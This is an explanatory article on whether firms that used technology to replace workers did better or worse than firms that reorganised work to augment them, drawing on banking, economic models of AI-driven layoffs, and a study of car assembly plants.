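# Automation-first and augmentation-first firms: which did better in manufacturing, banking and retail

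## What are automation-first and augmentation-first firms, and how can they be compared?

An automation-first firm adopts technology, such as robots, computer systems or self-service tills, mainly so that it needs fewer or less skilled workers, and leaves the rest of the work organised as before. An augmentation-first firm adopts technology and also changes its workers' skills, jobs and decision rights (what they may decide without asking a superior) so that they can contribute more.

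Many writers on management believe that augmentation-first firms, which used technology to make workers more productive, did better than automation-first rivals, which used it to replace workers. Riedl (2024), in *How to Use AI to Build Your Company’s Collective Intelligence*, called this the conventional wisdom and gave the usual reasons: a firm that automates thinks short-term, locks itself into one way of working and loses human intuition and skill. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in *The Turing Trap* (2022), argued that augmentation creates more value than imitating humans because it leads to new capabilities and products.

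In *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026) expect automation-first firms to do better at first, because savings on wages arrive quickly, and augmentation-first firms to overtake them once retraining and job redesign have produced results. Their new evidence is a survey of 1,294 desk workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Workers who suspected their employer wanted to replace them were the most likely to produce "workslop" (careless, low-quality work made with AI). The survey measured morale and self-reported behaviour, and De Neve and colleagues did not compare the employers' profits or growth, so it is still only a forecast that augmentation-first firms will overtake automation-first ones.

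The opposite view is also plausible. According to *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025), a firm in a highly competitive market may need to automate routine work to survive, because automation steadies its margins and lowers its costs below what labour-intensive rivals can match. Even if augmentation-first firms earn more on average, competition doesn't necessarily drive out the others, because a firm can stay open for decades while earning less than its rivals.

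### One machine, two strategies

Automation and augmentation are defined at the level of the individual tasks that make up a job. Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that a worker did. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a study of American firms, uses the term in this sense. Augmentation means that a machine or program makes a worker better at a task or able to do new ones, as when a diagnostic screen helps a mechanic find a fault sooner.

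The same machine can both automate and augment work, and the cash machine is the standard example. Before it arrived in the United States in 1968, customers had to see a teller to withdraw money. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* cites one estimate that each of these transactions cost the bank between 90 cents and $2. The cash machine automated the task and did it more cheaply.

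The effect on tellers is less clear. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, so about 19 tellers remained for every 20 before. According to Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, the remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time with customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell profitable services. The machines therefore automated one of the tellers' tasks and augmented their jobs.

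The cash machine gave tellers more time but did not make them better at selling loans. For that, the bank had to provide training, a desk away from the counter, and perhaps the authority to approve small loans. Suppose two banks install identical machines. One dismisses a third of its tellers and leaves the rest counting notes, while the other retrains its tellers to sell. The first bank is automation-first and the second is augmentation-first, even though the machines automated the same task in both, so the banks' invoices would not show the difference.

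The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers*, a 2026 paper based on interviews with executives, distinguishes needing less labour for each unit of output from spending less on labour. If a firm cuts headcount, its costs fall, but if it moves the freed hours to other work, it gets more output from the same wage bill.

Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. The management scholar Steven Miller, in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, described augmentation as automating smaller tasks within a job that a human still performs, which makes the difference one of degree. Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan go further in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, published in October 2026. They think the contrast suited AI that helped with single tasks but fits poorly now that AI agents can carry out entire workflows under human supervision. Their objection is fair for the division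 of tasks but weaker for the comparison of firms, because a firm whose agents run a whole workflow still has to choose whether to shed the people who ran it or build new work around them.

It is hard to tell which choice a firm made. In the survey by De Neve and colleagues, 81% of senior leaders thought their organisation was using AI to augment its people, compared with 53% of employees without managerial duties. When the US Census Bureau asked firms why they had adopted advanced technologies, the most common answers were to improve the quality of a process, to upgrade an old one and to automate tasks. Firms with a single motive are probably rare, and a firm's decisions about jobs, training and authority are better evidence of its strategy than its executives' announcements.

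### Zuboff's distinction

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff drew a related distinction in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, after spending several years in workplaces that were moving to computers. Management Today's review, *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), lists eight workplaces, including three pulp mills, an office that handled dental insurance claims and the Brazilian offices of a multinational bank.

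Zuboff argued that information technology, unlike earlier machinery, can replace manual work and also produce a record of the process that people can study. A power loom, by contrast, only replaces a weaver's hands. She called the replacement "automating" and the production of information "informating", and according to Shoshana Zuboff's website, this duality is unique to information technology. In a pulp mill, say, a system that opens a valve also logs temperatures and flows, and an operator who learns to read the log may spot ways to run the mill better. At the Brazilian bank where she did fieldwork, staff used the database to develop new, customised services.

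Informating differs slightly from augmentation because it describes what the technology makes available, which managers may use for purposes other than augmenting workers. A Los Angeles Times review (1988) reported that Zuboff expected managers, in the short term, to use the new systems to scrutinise workers. Her lasting contribution to comparing the two kinds of firm is the idea that managers can choose how to use the technology, and that a firm that only automates wastes half of what the technology offers. She did not test whether such firms lost money. Her close study of eight workplaces was a good way to see how computers changed work, but it could not have shown how rival firms fared.

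### Four cells and two comparisons

If the technology leaves the choice open, buying a machine and changing the work are separate decisions. Rockwell's *Automation and Adaptation* (2019), a set of three case studies, treats them as technological and organisational innovation. Putting the two in a two-by-two table gives four categories.

| | Firm leaves work as it was | Firm reorganises work |
|---|---|---|
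| **Firm does not adopt the technology** | Traditional firm | Reorganised firm without the technology |
| **Firm adopts the technology** | Automation-first firm | Augmentation-first firm |

Reorganisation here covers changes in who does which tasks, who makes decisions, and how the firm trains and pays its workers. The scheme is a simplification. A firm might reorganise to reduce its workers' skill and discretion, and it would then count as automation-first despite the reorganisation. Another might buy a robot only for precision, not to cut staff, and still leave jobs unchanged.

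The table allows two comparisons, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The adoption comparison is between firms that automated (the bottom row) and firms that did not (the top row). The reorganisation comparison is within the bottom row, between firms that automated and reorganised work and firms that automated and left work unchanged. The popular claim is about the reorganisation comparison. Evidence that firms with robots outgrew firms without them cannot confirm or refute that claim, because the firms with robots may have been of either kind. Such evidence does bear on the cruder belief that a firm does worse by automating than by doing nothing.

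To show that new technology and reorganisation are complements, a researcher needs the firms in the top right cell, which reorganised without the technology. Two investments are complements if each raises profit more when the firm also makes the other. Suppose that the technology alone raises profit by 5%, reorganisation alone also raises it by 5%, and doing both raises it by 10%. The augmentation-first firm then beats the automation-first firm by five points, but the investments are not complements, because reorganisation adds the same five points with or without the technology.

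Most studies of robots make only the adoption comparison, mainly because of limits in the data. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how researchers in several countries used import records to identify firms with robots, while others relied on investment surveys in Spain and the Netherlands. Import records show that a firm bought a robot in a certain year, but not whether the operator learned to program it or was asked where to put it. The Census Bureau's survey, which went to more than 300,000 American firms, was unusually detailed, with questions on motives, headcount and skills. Between 30% and 40% of adopters, depending on the technology, reported that it had raised their need for skill, and almost none reported a fall. This hints that many firms reorganised work, though they may just have let their least skilled workers go.

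### What counts as doing better

Researchers have used at least five measures: labour productivity, total factor productivity, profit, market share and survival. Labour productivity is output or value added per worker or per hour, where value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, including capital. A firm can do well on one measure and badly on another, and labour productivity is the most likely to make an automation-first firm look better than it is.

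Take an invented firm with 100 workers. It buys machines and dismisses 20 people. Service gets worse, and some customers leave.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 80 |
| Value added | $10.0m | $9.0m |
| Wages, at $60,000 each | $6.0m | $4.8m |
| Yearly cost of equipment | $2.0m | $2.6m |
| Profit | $2.0m | $1.6m |
| Value added per worker | $100,000 | $112,500 |
| Value added per dollar of labour and equipment | $1.25 | $1.22 |

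Labour productivity has risen by 12.5%, but profit has fallen by a fifth. Value added per dollar of inputs, a rough proxy for total factor productivity, has also fallen.

The problem goes deeper than a contrived example. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use to interpret their survey, each firm charges a fixed markup over its costs, and it follows that

sales per worker = markup × average wage ÷ labour's share of costs.

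With a markup of 1.2, an average wage of $50,000 and a labour share of 60%, sales per worker are $100,000. If automation lowers the labour share to 50%, they rise to $120,000. The formula does not include the size of the cost saving, so a machine that barely lowered total costs would give the same result as one that lowered them by a third. In the same model, a firm that becomes more efficient with all its inputs at once raises its total factor productivity, but its price falls in proportion and its sales per worker do not change. An augmentation-first firm with gains of that kind would therefore show no improvement on the measure that researchers can most easily compute.

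The other measures can also mislead. A firm can gain market share by charging low prices and lose money on every sale. Survival is a crude measure because a weak firm may last for years on a rich parent company's money, while a healthy one disappears from the register when a rival buys it at a good price. If De Neve and colleagues are right that augmentation begins with a longer and deeper dip, a study that stops after two years will favour automation-first firms whatever happens later.

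### Who adopts in the first place

Comparisons of adopters with other firms can be distorted by selection into adoption, which means that firms that were already better, or about to grow, are more likely to buy the technology. Their better results can then look like an effect of the technology.

Adopters can have a huge head start. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo counted 598 robot adopters among 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. These adopters were about 1% of the firms but had 20% of the employment, so the average adopter was more than twenty times as large as the average non-adopter. In the American survey, too, adopters were larger than other firms, and firms that paid higher wages were more likely to adopt. Firms in that survey that used advanced technologies had 15% higher labour productivity, but Acemoglu, Anderson and their co-authors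 present this figure as descriptive, not as the effect of the technology.

Economists often deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels. If firms that bought robots increased their sales by 30% over five years, while otherwise similar firms without robots increased theirs by 20%, the estimated effect of the robots is the difference, ten percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of any fixed advantage, such as a good location or a founder's talent, as long as it affects the level of sales and not their growth.

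The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same pace without robots, which nobody can check directly. Researchers look at the years before adoption, and the assumption is more believable if the two groups grew at the same pace then. It can still be wrong, because a firm that wins a large contract may buy robots to fulfil it, and the contract would have raised its sales anyway.

Competition causes a second difficulty, because adopters can grow by taking sales from their rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues found this effect, called business stealing, in France. Suppose that both groups would have grown by 25% if nobody had bought robots, but the adopters took customers from the rest, so the adopters grew by 30% and their rivals by 20%. The method would show a ten-point gap. That gap correctly measures how far the adopters pulled ahead, but it is twice the five points that the robots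 added to the adopters' sales growth.

Selection bias is at least as serious a problem when comparing firms by how they reorganised. Capable managers are probably more likely to retrain their staff and to do many other things well, so an augmentation-first firm may succeed because of its managers rather than the retraining. Few datasets record reorganisation year by year, so researchers often cannot even compare how firms changed over time.

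An ideal experiment would remove the problem by assigning several hundred comparable firms at random to the four cells. Each firm would keep to its assignment for about ten years, and researchers would record its results on every yardstick, including whether it closed. Some markets would contain a mixture of strategies, to show which firms take customers from which. Others would contain only one, to show what each strategy yields when there are no rivals of another kind to take customers from. Nobody has run this experiment across whole firms, and it is hard to imagine owners agreeing to dismiss a third of their staff because of a random assignment. Researchers have had to work with firms that chose their own strategies, and with case histories, in which famous failures are probably over-represented.

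## Why might competition punish firms that replace workers, and why might it reward them?

Competition might punish firms that replace workers because rivals can buy the same machines. Rivals would soon match the saving in labour, and customers would end up with it through lower prices. The firms would also have lost workers' knowledge that the machines do not replace. Reorganising work is harder to copy than buying equipment, so firms that used the machines to augment their workers would keep an advantage over firms that only automated, even once every firm owned the machines.

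### Testing the case for punishment

Suppose every firm in a market makes a product for $100 a unit and sells it for $105. One firm automates, cuts its cost to $90 and earns $15 a unit instead of $5. Most of its rivals then buy the same machine, and the firms undercut one another until the price is $95. Firms with the machine are back to earning $5 a unit, but a firm that never bought it now loses $5 a unit. Copying therefore at most removes the extra profit from automating early, and it still leaves firms that automate better off than those that don't.

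Copying can also be slow. *Supplier Relations and Adoption of New Technology*, which draws on a survey of the American car industry, found that parts suppliers whose customers kept them at arm's length often didn't buy computer-controlled machine tools even where the machines would have made them more efficient, presumably because a supplier that may lose its contract can't count on recovering the price of a machine. For these suppliers, one more year of contract length would have raised the adoption rate by an estimated 30%. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008) also points out that firms often have major problems fitting a new technology into their production. A firm that earns a lot on each unit loses a lot when output drops, so it may put off the change. Early adopters could therefore keep their savings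 for years.

How much knowledge a firm loses depends on whom it dismisses. An operator may know that a certain valve sticks in cold weather, and the firm loses that knowledge with the operator if nobody wrote it down. But a firm can automate most of the work and keep the people who know most. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model of firms using AI that makes confident mistakes, which only someone who knows the subject can spot. In the model, a firm that automates its junior work does best by hiring fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, who check the output and refer fewer problems to expensive experts. A firm that uses the AI to augment its juniors can hire people who know less. The model describes what a well-run firm would do, however, and a firm that dismissed its most experienced people because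 they earned the most could still lose knowledge it needed.

The claim that rivals can't easily copy reorganisation is the strongest part of the argument. If a rival has an independent 90% chance of copying each of ten practices correctly, its chance of getting all ten right is only 35%. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how the parts of an organisation fit together, accept that complex systems can give a firm a significant advantage because they are hard to imitate. They add that the same complexity makes these systems hard to manage deliberately, so many firms that try to build one will presumably fail.

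A lead built on reorganisation probably lasts longer than one built on a machine, but rivals can still copy it. Lean production, the system developed at Toyota, combines small stocks with broadly trained workers who solve problems on the shop floor. By the early 1990s Toyota, Honda and Nissan had all launched luxury brands, and many buyers decided they could get luxury for less. According to the magazine strategy+business, Mercedes responded by finally taking lean production seriously, and its factories came much closer to worldwide standards of efficiency.

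### When automation and reorganisation are complements

Even a reorganisation that nobody can copy helps a firm only if it is profitable. The popular argument also depends on machines being more profitable when firms reorganise around them.

In the 1980s, manufacturers were moving from mass production towards making many products, emphasising quality and responding quickly to the market. Changes in equipment, strategy and organisation seemed to arrive together. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1990), gives the standard explanation, which is that each change made the others more profitable. Equipment that switches quickly between products makes small batches cheap. Small batches let the firm hold less stock and update its products more often, which makes flexible equipment more valuable. When the price of such equipment falls, the firm's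 best response is to change many things at once.

Applied to automation and reorganisation, the condition for complementarity is

profit with both − profit with reorganisation only > profit with automation only − profit with neither.

The left side is the profit that automation adds in a firm that has reorganised, and the right side is the profit it adds in a firm that has not. Rearranging the terms shows that if reorganisation increases the profit from automation, automation also increases the profit from reorganisation. For choices that vary by degree, such as hours of training, the equivalent condition is that the mixed partial derivative of profit is positive, meaning that the gain from a little more of one rises with the amount of the other. Milgrom and Roberts's method also works for all-or-nothing choices and for changes that are profitable only once they are large, which the usual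 calculus of small adjustments handles badly.

An invented example, with costs in dollars per unit, shows how this affects competition.

| | Work as before | Work reorganised |
|---|---|---|
| **No automation** | 100 | 95 |
| **Automation** | 90 | 78 |

Automation saves $10 a unit if the firm leaves work as it was and $17 if it reorganises. At a given price and volume, a lower cost means a higher profit, so the condition holds. Together the two changes save $22, which is $7 more than they would if their effects simply added up.

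Suppose the product sells for $97. The unchanged firm loses $3 a unit and the automation-first firm earns $7, so someone comparing only these two firms would conclude that the market rewards replacing workers. Then an augmentation-first firm enters and cuts the price to $85. It still earns $7 a unit, while the automation-first firm loses $5 and the unchanged firm loses $15. The automation-first firm has the same machine and the same costs as before, but it now loses money because a rival can sell for less. If the augmentation-first firm can't expand, or chooses to keep the price at $97 and earn $19 a unit, the automation-first firm can continue to earn $7.

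The table leaves out the cost of making the change. A firm that has already automated would save another $12 a unit by reorganising, but if retraining and lost output would cost more than $12 for each unit it expects to make, it should stop at automation. An automation-first firm may therefore have been right to stop there, even if a rival with better managers or cheaper training gained by reorganising.

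The general evidence on whether real firms resemble the table is mixed. Ennen and Richter found 73 empirical studies of complementarity published between 1988 and 2008. Forty-four tested interactions between a few separate elements, and their results conflicted, especially for management practices and policies. The other 29 compared whole systems of practices, and almost all found that organisations with a full system did better. Perhaps complementarity appears only when all the parts are in place. But almost all the studies measured performance at a single time, so better management could also explain the result. Ennen and Richter found more support for combinations of unlike resources than for pairs of similar practices, which mildly supports the idea that machines and skilled workers are complements.

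### Half-changed firms

In the table, automation alone still lowers costs, but automation and reorganisation can be so complementary that making only one of the changes is worse than making neither. Suppose the unchanged firm's cost is again $100, but automation alone raises it to $104, reorganisation alone raises it to $102, and both together lower it to $80. A factory's costs might rise if it buys an expensive machine that can switch products in minutes but runs one product on it for weeks, because the sales department still takes only large orders and the operators have to wait for a technician to reprogram it. The factory is then paying for flexibility it doesn't use. Costs might also rise if it keeps the old machine but trains its operators to handle many products, since they can't use their new skills. General Motors in the 1980s is the usual real example of a firm that bought the machines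 without changing the work around them.

Even careful managers can get stuck at $100. If they try one change at a time and keep only those that lower costs, they will reject both, because each change alone raises costs, even though the two together would lower them to $80. Ennen and Richter compare the possible combinations to a landscape with several peaks, where a firm that takes only small uphill steps may stop on a low one.

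*Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a study of a large survey of European firms between 1992 and 1996, offers some support for the popular argument. Firms that made the full set of changes tended to perform well, while piecemeal changes brought little benefit. Information technology was the exception, bringing benefits even without the other changes. That weakens the argument, which is about firms that adopt technology and change little else.

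A firm that has changed only half of its work may also be partway through a sensible plan. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that even when a process needs two strongly complementary inputs, a firm may do better to upgrade them at different dates if each upgrade has a fixed cost. A researcher who visited between the two dates would see an automation-first firm, and might record the temporary disruption that Holmes and colleagues describe as proof that its strategy had failed.

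### Why replacement may pay

Competition might reward firms that replace workers because automation can lower their costs. A firm with lower costs can earn more on each unit, or cut its price and take customers from rivals, as French firms with robots seem to have done. It may lose some knowledge and flexibility, but it still gains if the savings are larger than that loss.

Taxes can add to the saving. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and none on a machine. If a worker earns $50,000 a year and a machine does the same job for $52,000, the machine costs $2,000 more before tax. With the tax, the worker costs $53,825, so the firm saves $1,825 by choosing the machine. A rival that kept the worker would be at a disadvantage.

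Such a machine is an extreme case of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. An automated telephone menu that is a little cheaper than a receptionist may be an example. Automation removes tasks from workers, but by lowering costs it can also expand output and create demand for the tasks that people still do. When the saving is small, the expansion is small too, and workers lose without much gain to anyone else. But a small saving is enough to make the purchase worthwhile for the firm, which can end up slightly ahead of a competitor that doesn't automate.

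Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" argues more broadly that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate and too little to augment. He compares two ventures that each use AI to make a billion dollars of profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and taxes on workers' income, so the second has a much lighter total tax burden. "Turing" refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The trap Brynjolfsson worries about is that as machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on the people who control the machines, who then have little reason to change course.

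Contrary to popular belief, augmentation-first firms may not win. Even if augmentation creates more value in total, as Brynjolfsson argues, a firm keeps only part of it. If augmented workers can demand higher wages or take their new skills to a rival, the owners may earn more from automation, which creates a smaller gain that they don't have to share. And if firms do profit more from replacing workers, competition will tend to reinforce replacement, because the firms that do so will have more profit to invest.

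### The AI Layoff Trap

In two theoretical models from 2026, automation can reduce every firm's sales because workers who lose their jobs spend less. Comparisons of single firms would miss this effect.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms that each choose how many tasks to automate. Invented figures make the steps easier to follow.

1. There are seven firms. A task costs $100 if a worker does it and $70 if AI does it, so a firm saves $30 by automating the task.
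2. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and is left $70 short.
3. Workers spend half of their income on this industry's product, so the industry loses $35 of sales.
4. All seven firms sell the same product at the same price and share the loss equally, at $5 each.
5. The automating firm therefore gains $30 − $5 = $25. The other six lose $5 each, or $30 between them, so the industry as a whole is $5 worse off.

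The next table gives the change in one firm's profit for each task, depending on what the other six do.

| | Six rivals keep their workers | Six rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its workers** | $0 | −$30 |
| **Firm automates** | +$25 | −$5 |

The firm is $25 better off if it automates, whatever its rivals do. All seven firms reason the same way, so each automates and ends up $5 worse off than if all had kept their workers. An agreement not to automate wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, which is $30 here.

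The shared loss falls on all firms, so it does not punish automation in particular. The worst result in the table, −$30, belongs to a firm that keeps its workers while its rivals automate. It loses as many sales as they do but has no savings to offset the loss. A researcher who compared it with its six rivals would find the rivals $30 a task ahead and might conclude that automation had paid, even though the industry as a whole had lost money.

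The example assumes that every task is equally easy to automate. In the fuller model, each further task costs more to integrate, and firms stop partway. If *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the sales lost to the industry, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which integration gets more expensive, then

share of tasks each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

share that would maximise joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*.

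The only difference is that each firm counts just its own share of the lost sales. Suppose AI costs $30 a task instead of $70, so that *s* is $70, and let *ℓ* be $35, *N* seven and *k* $100. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, when 35% would be best for them all. The gap widens with more firms, while a monopolist would choose 35% because it bears the whole loss. With these numbers, the seven firms still earn slightly more than if none had automated, but they lose most of the possible gain. Automation is more likely to leave firms worse off than if none had automated when the saving is small compared with the lost sales, as with so-so automation.

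The result depends on several assumptions. One is that displaced workers don't replace their lost income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand, and firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that AI does each task no better than a person, that output stays the same, and that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits on that product, the problem shrinks.

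The most doubtful number is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. Half is plausible for a large part of the economy but far too high for a single trade. If workers spent 2% of their income on the product, each automated task would cost the industry $1.40 in sales, and the $30 saving would easily outweigh it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model with one industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. This is fair, but the trap then needs large layoffs in many industries at about the same time. They acknowledge that displacement had not reached that scale and speed when they wrote.

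### The Reverse Big Push

In the layoff trap, a firm gains by automating no matter what other firms do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) instead describes a market in which a firm's best choice depends on what the others choose. The firms are local service businesses, such as law practices, design studios and accounting offices, that all have access to the same AI. Each can keep a team of specialists to work with the AI or let the AI do much of the team's work.

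A firm with a team offers better service and can charge more for it, so AI fees take a smaller part of each dollar of sales. But it has to pay the team even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI by the job, and the fees go to a supplier outside the region. It follows that a firm should keep its team if

extra margin per dollar of sales × sales > payroll saved by automating.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team costs $40,000. After paying for AI but before wages, a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales, and a firm that has replaced its whole team keeps 50 cents. The team therefore adds 40 cents per dollar and pays for itself once sales pass $100,000. Clients outside the region spend $90,000 at each firm. Workers spend half their wages on local services, so sales at each firm are $110,000 if all firms keep their teams and $90,000 if all automate.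 A single firm is too small to change these totals. Its profit is as follows.

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its team** | $59,000 | $41,000 |
| **Firm automates** | $55,000 | $45,000 |

A firm does better by keeping its team if other firms keep theirs, and by automating if they automate. Either situation can last, although every firm earns $14,000 more when all keep their teams. If all the firms had automated, one that rebuilt its team alone would see its profit fall from $45,000 to $41,000, because it would pay for the team itself while the team's spending was spread across all the other firms. When firms reorganise at different times, the outcome can depend on their expectations. With the same number of teams remaining, firms automate if they expect demand to shrink and rebuild if they expect it to grow.

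The result changes if better AI lets an automated firm keep 60 cents of each dollar. Automating then earns a firm $66,000 if the others keep their teams and $54,000 if they don't, so it is the better choice either way. But when all firms automate, each earns $54,000 instead of the $59,000 it earned with a team, which is the layoff trap again. If an automated firm keeps 80 cents, each earns $72,000 when all automate, so replacing workers is the most profitable choice for the firms together as well as for each alone.

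Banerjee and Wang assume, rather than derive, that firms with teams earn a higher margin. They also assume a fixed payroll and AI fees that leave the region. Their result also requires displaced workers to lose income they would have spent locally. Both outcomes can last under a narrower range of conditions if those workers soon find other jobs, or if wages fall enough to make teams cheap again. The range can widen if local people own the firms, because automated firms still send more money out of the region in AI fees.

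Each firm in this model dominates its own line of business, where its only competitor is a generic AI service. The firms don't compete with one another for customers, and they affect each other's sales only through what their workers and owners spend. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether a law practice with a full team would take clients from a nearby automated practice. Its prediction applies to whole regions, so a researcher testing it would have to compare places where most firms kept their teams with similar places where most did not.

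## Did the car makers that automated most do best?

In the late 1980s the best car assembly plants in the world were, on average, also the most automated. But among highly automated plants, those that kept traditional mass production needed about a third more labour per car than those with lean production, and their cars had more defects. Automation and reorganisation both seem to have helped, though it is less clear that each made the other more valuable.

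### How to compare car plants

The evidence comes from the International Assembly Plant Study, which John Krafcik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 1986 by comparing four plants. By 1990 he and John Paul MacDuffie had survey answers from 70 plants. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) summarised the results for the 62 that made ordinary cars in large volumes.

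They measured labour productivity as hours of work per car. They counted the hours of everyone in the plant, including managers, but only for the welding, painting and assembly tasks that almost every plant does itself. This way, a plant that also stamped its own body panels would not look less productive. They adjusted for the size of the car and for options such as sunroofs, but not for automation, because they wanted to see its effect.

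To measure quality, they used a 1989 survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, which asked American owners about problems with their new cars. They counted only faults that an assembly plant can cause, such as scratched paint, water leaks and badly fitting panels, and left out engine trouble. For plants that sold no cars in the United States, they used the company's own data.

Their main measure of automation was the percentage of production steps done by machines, which averaged 24%. They also scored each plant's work organisation, with 100 meaning fully lean. Half of the score was for keeping buffers small, meaning the spare parts, half-finished cars and repair space that keep a plant running when something goes wrong. The other half covered how the plant used its people: whether they worked in teams, rotated between jobs, inspected their own work and made suggestions, and how the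 company hired, trained and paid them. Lean production needs both because if a plant holds only a few hours' worth of parts, a faulty batch soon stops the line, and somebody on the line has to be able to find the cause.

MacDuffie and Krafcik called plants with above-average scores lean and the rest mass-production plants. An augmentation-first firm would run something like a highly automated lean plant, and an automation-first firm something like a highly automated mass-production plant. The match is loose because the scores describe a plant's practices, not its owner's reasons for buying machines.

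Hours per car also leave out the cost of the machines. MacDuffie and Pil explained in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, a reply to critics, that comparable figures for capital were impossible to get across countries. They cited research that found American and Japanese car companies had nearly equal output per unit of capital, which suggests that extra machinery alone did not explain the Japanese companies' lead in labour productivity. But that research compared whole companies, so a single plant in the survey could still have spent more on machines than it saved in labour.

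### Gains that nearly add up

MacDuffie and Krafcik divided the plants into four groups by whether they were above or below average on automation and on work organisation. These are the average results for each group.

| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours per car, 73 defects per 100 cars |
| **High automation** | 30 hours per car, 79 defects per 100 cars | 22 hours per car, 49 defects per 100 cars |

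The reorganisation comparison, in the bottom row, favours the popular view. Among highly automated plants, the lean ones used eight fewer hours per car and had 30 fewer defects per 100 cars. The left column is evidence against the cruder belief that a firm does worse by automating than by doing nothing. Mass-production plants with high automation used 11 fewer hours per car than those with little. They also used five fewer hours than lean plants with little automation, but did not have fewer defects.

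Automation and lean production are complements if automation is worth more in a lean plant. It was worth slightly more in labour saved, as high automation went with a saving of 13 hours a car in lean plants and 11 in mass-production plants. If an hour of labour costs $30, an illustrative figure, automation saved $390 a car in lean plants and $330 in the others, so combining the two saved an extra $60. There was no extra gain in quality, since automation went with 24 fewer defects in lean plants and 25 fewer in mass-production plants.

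How much more automation helped lean plants than mass-production plants depends partly on the units. In cars per thousand hours of work, high automation raised output from 24.4 to 33.3 in mass-production plants, a gain of 8.9, and from 28.6 to 45.5 in lean plants, a gain of 16.9. The second gain is almost twice the first because lean plants cut the hours per car by 13 from 35, a bigger proportional change than the mass-production plants' cut of 11 from 41. For a company that expects to sell a fixed number of cars, the hours saved are the better guide to profit, and the extra gain is small, at two hours per car. A company that could sell every car its workers had time to build would have more reason to combine high automation with lean production.

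### Does automation need lean production?

MacDuffie and Krafcik argued that a plant needs lean production to use a high level of automation effectively, which is a stronger conclusion than their averages support.

They had a plausible explanation. Every complicated machine has quirks that stop it from running at full capacity. In a mass-production plant, specialists or the machine's supplier install it and get it working, then take what they learned to the next job. In a lean plant, the operators often do this work themselves, so they know the machine's faults and can keep improving it. Japanese plants called this "giving wisdom to the machine". Workers and engineers in such plants had cut the time to change the dies in a stamping press from several hours to under ten minutes, often without much new equipment.

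As evidence, MacDuffie and Krafcik compared the correlation between automation and hours per car, which was −0.79 in the 21 lean plants and −0.56 in the 36 mass-production plants for which they had the data. (A correlation of −1 would mean that hours fell in a perfect straight line as automation rose, and 0 would mean no such pattern.) Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in hours that automation accounted for, about 62% among lean plants and 31% among the others.

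However, a correlation measures how closely the plants follow a line, not how steep the line is. If each additional percentage point of automation saved half an hour per car in both kinds of plant, but mass-production plants also differed a lot in how often their lines broke down, their correlation would be weaker even though automation saved them just as much labour. The samples were also small. By a standard statistical test, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven if the true correlations were equal.

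The averages don't settle the matter either, because very few plants were lean and had little automation. A test of complementarity needs these plants most, as with the firms in the top right cell of the earlier two-by-two scheme. If a few more of them had raised the group's average from 35 hours to 38, automation would have saved 16 hours in lean plants, and the case for complementarity would look good. If they had lowered the average to 32, automation would have saved 10 hours, less than in mass-production plants.

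When a machine takes over a step, the direct labour for that step disappears from the hours count, so more automation tends to mean fewer hours almost by definition. The relationship between automation and hours is informative mainly because a plant can lose those savings by hiring people to repair and supervise the machines.

MacDuffie and Krafcik's best argument concerns the very top of the industry. They also grouped the plants by their results.

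| Group | Plants | Steps automated | Lean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average on productivity and quality | 19 | 16% | 32 |
| Above average on productivity only | 6 | 32% | 35 |
| Above average on both | 15 | about 30% | 54 |
| World class on both | 6 | 36% | 82 |

The first group differs from the other three in how automated its plants are. Those three have similar levels of automation but different lean scores. MacDuffie and Krafcik inferred that a mass-production plant gains by going from very little automation to a moderate amount, and that going further helps only in a lean plant. This claim is more careful than their general one and may well be right, but it is based largely on six plants.

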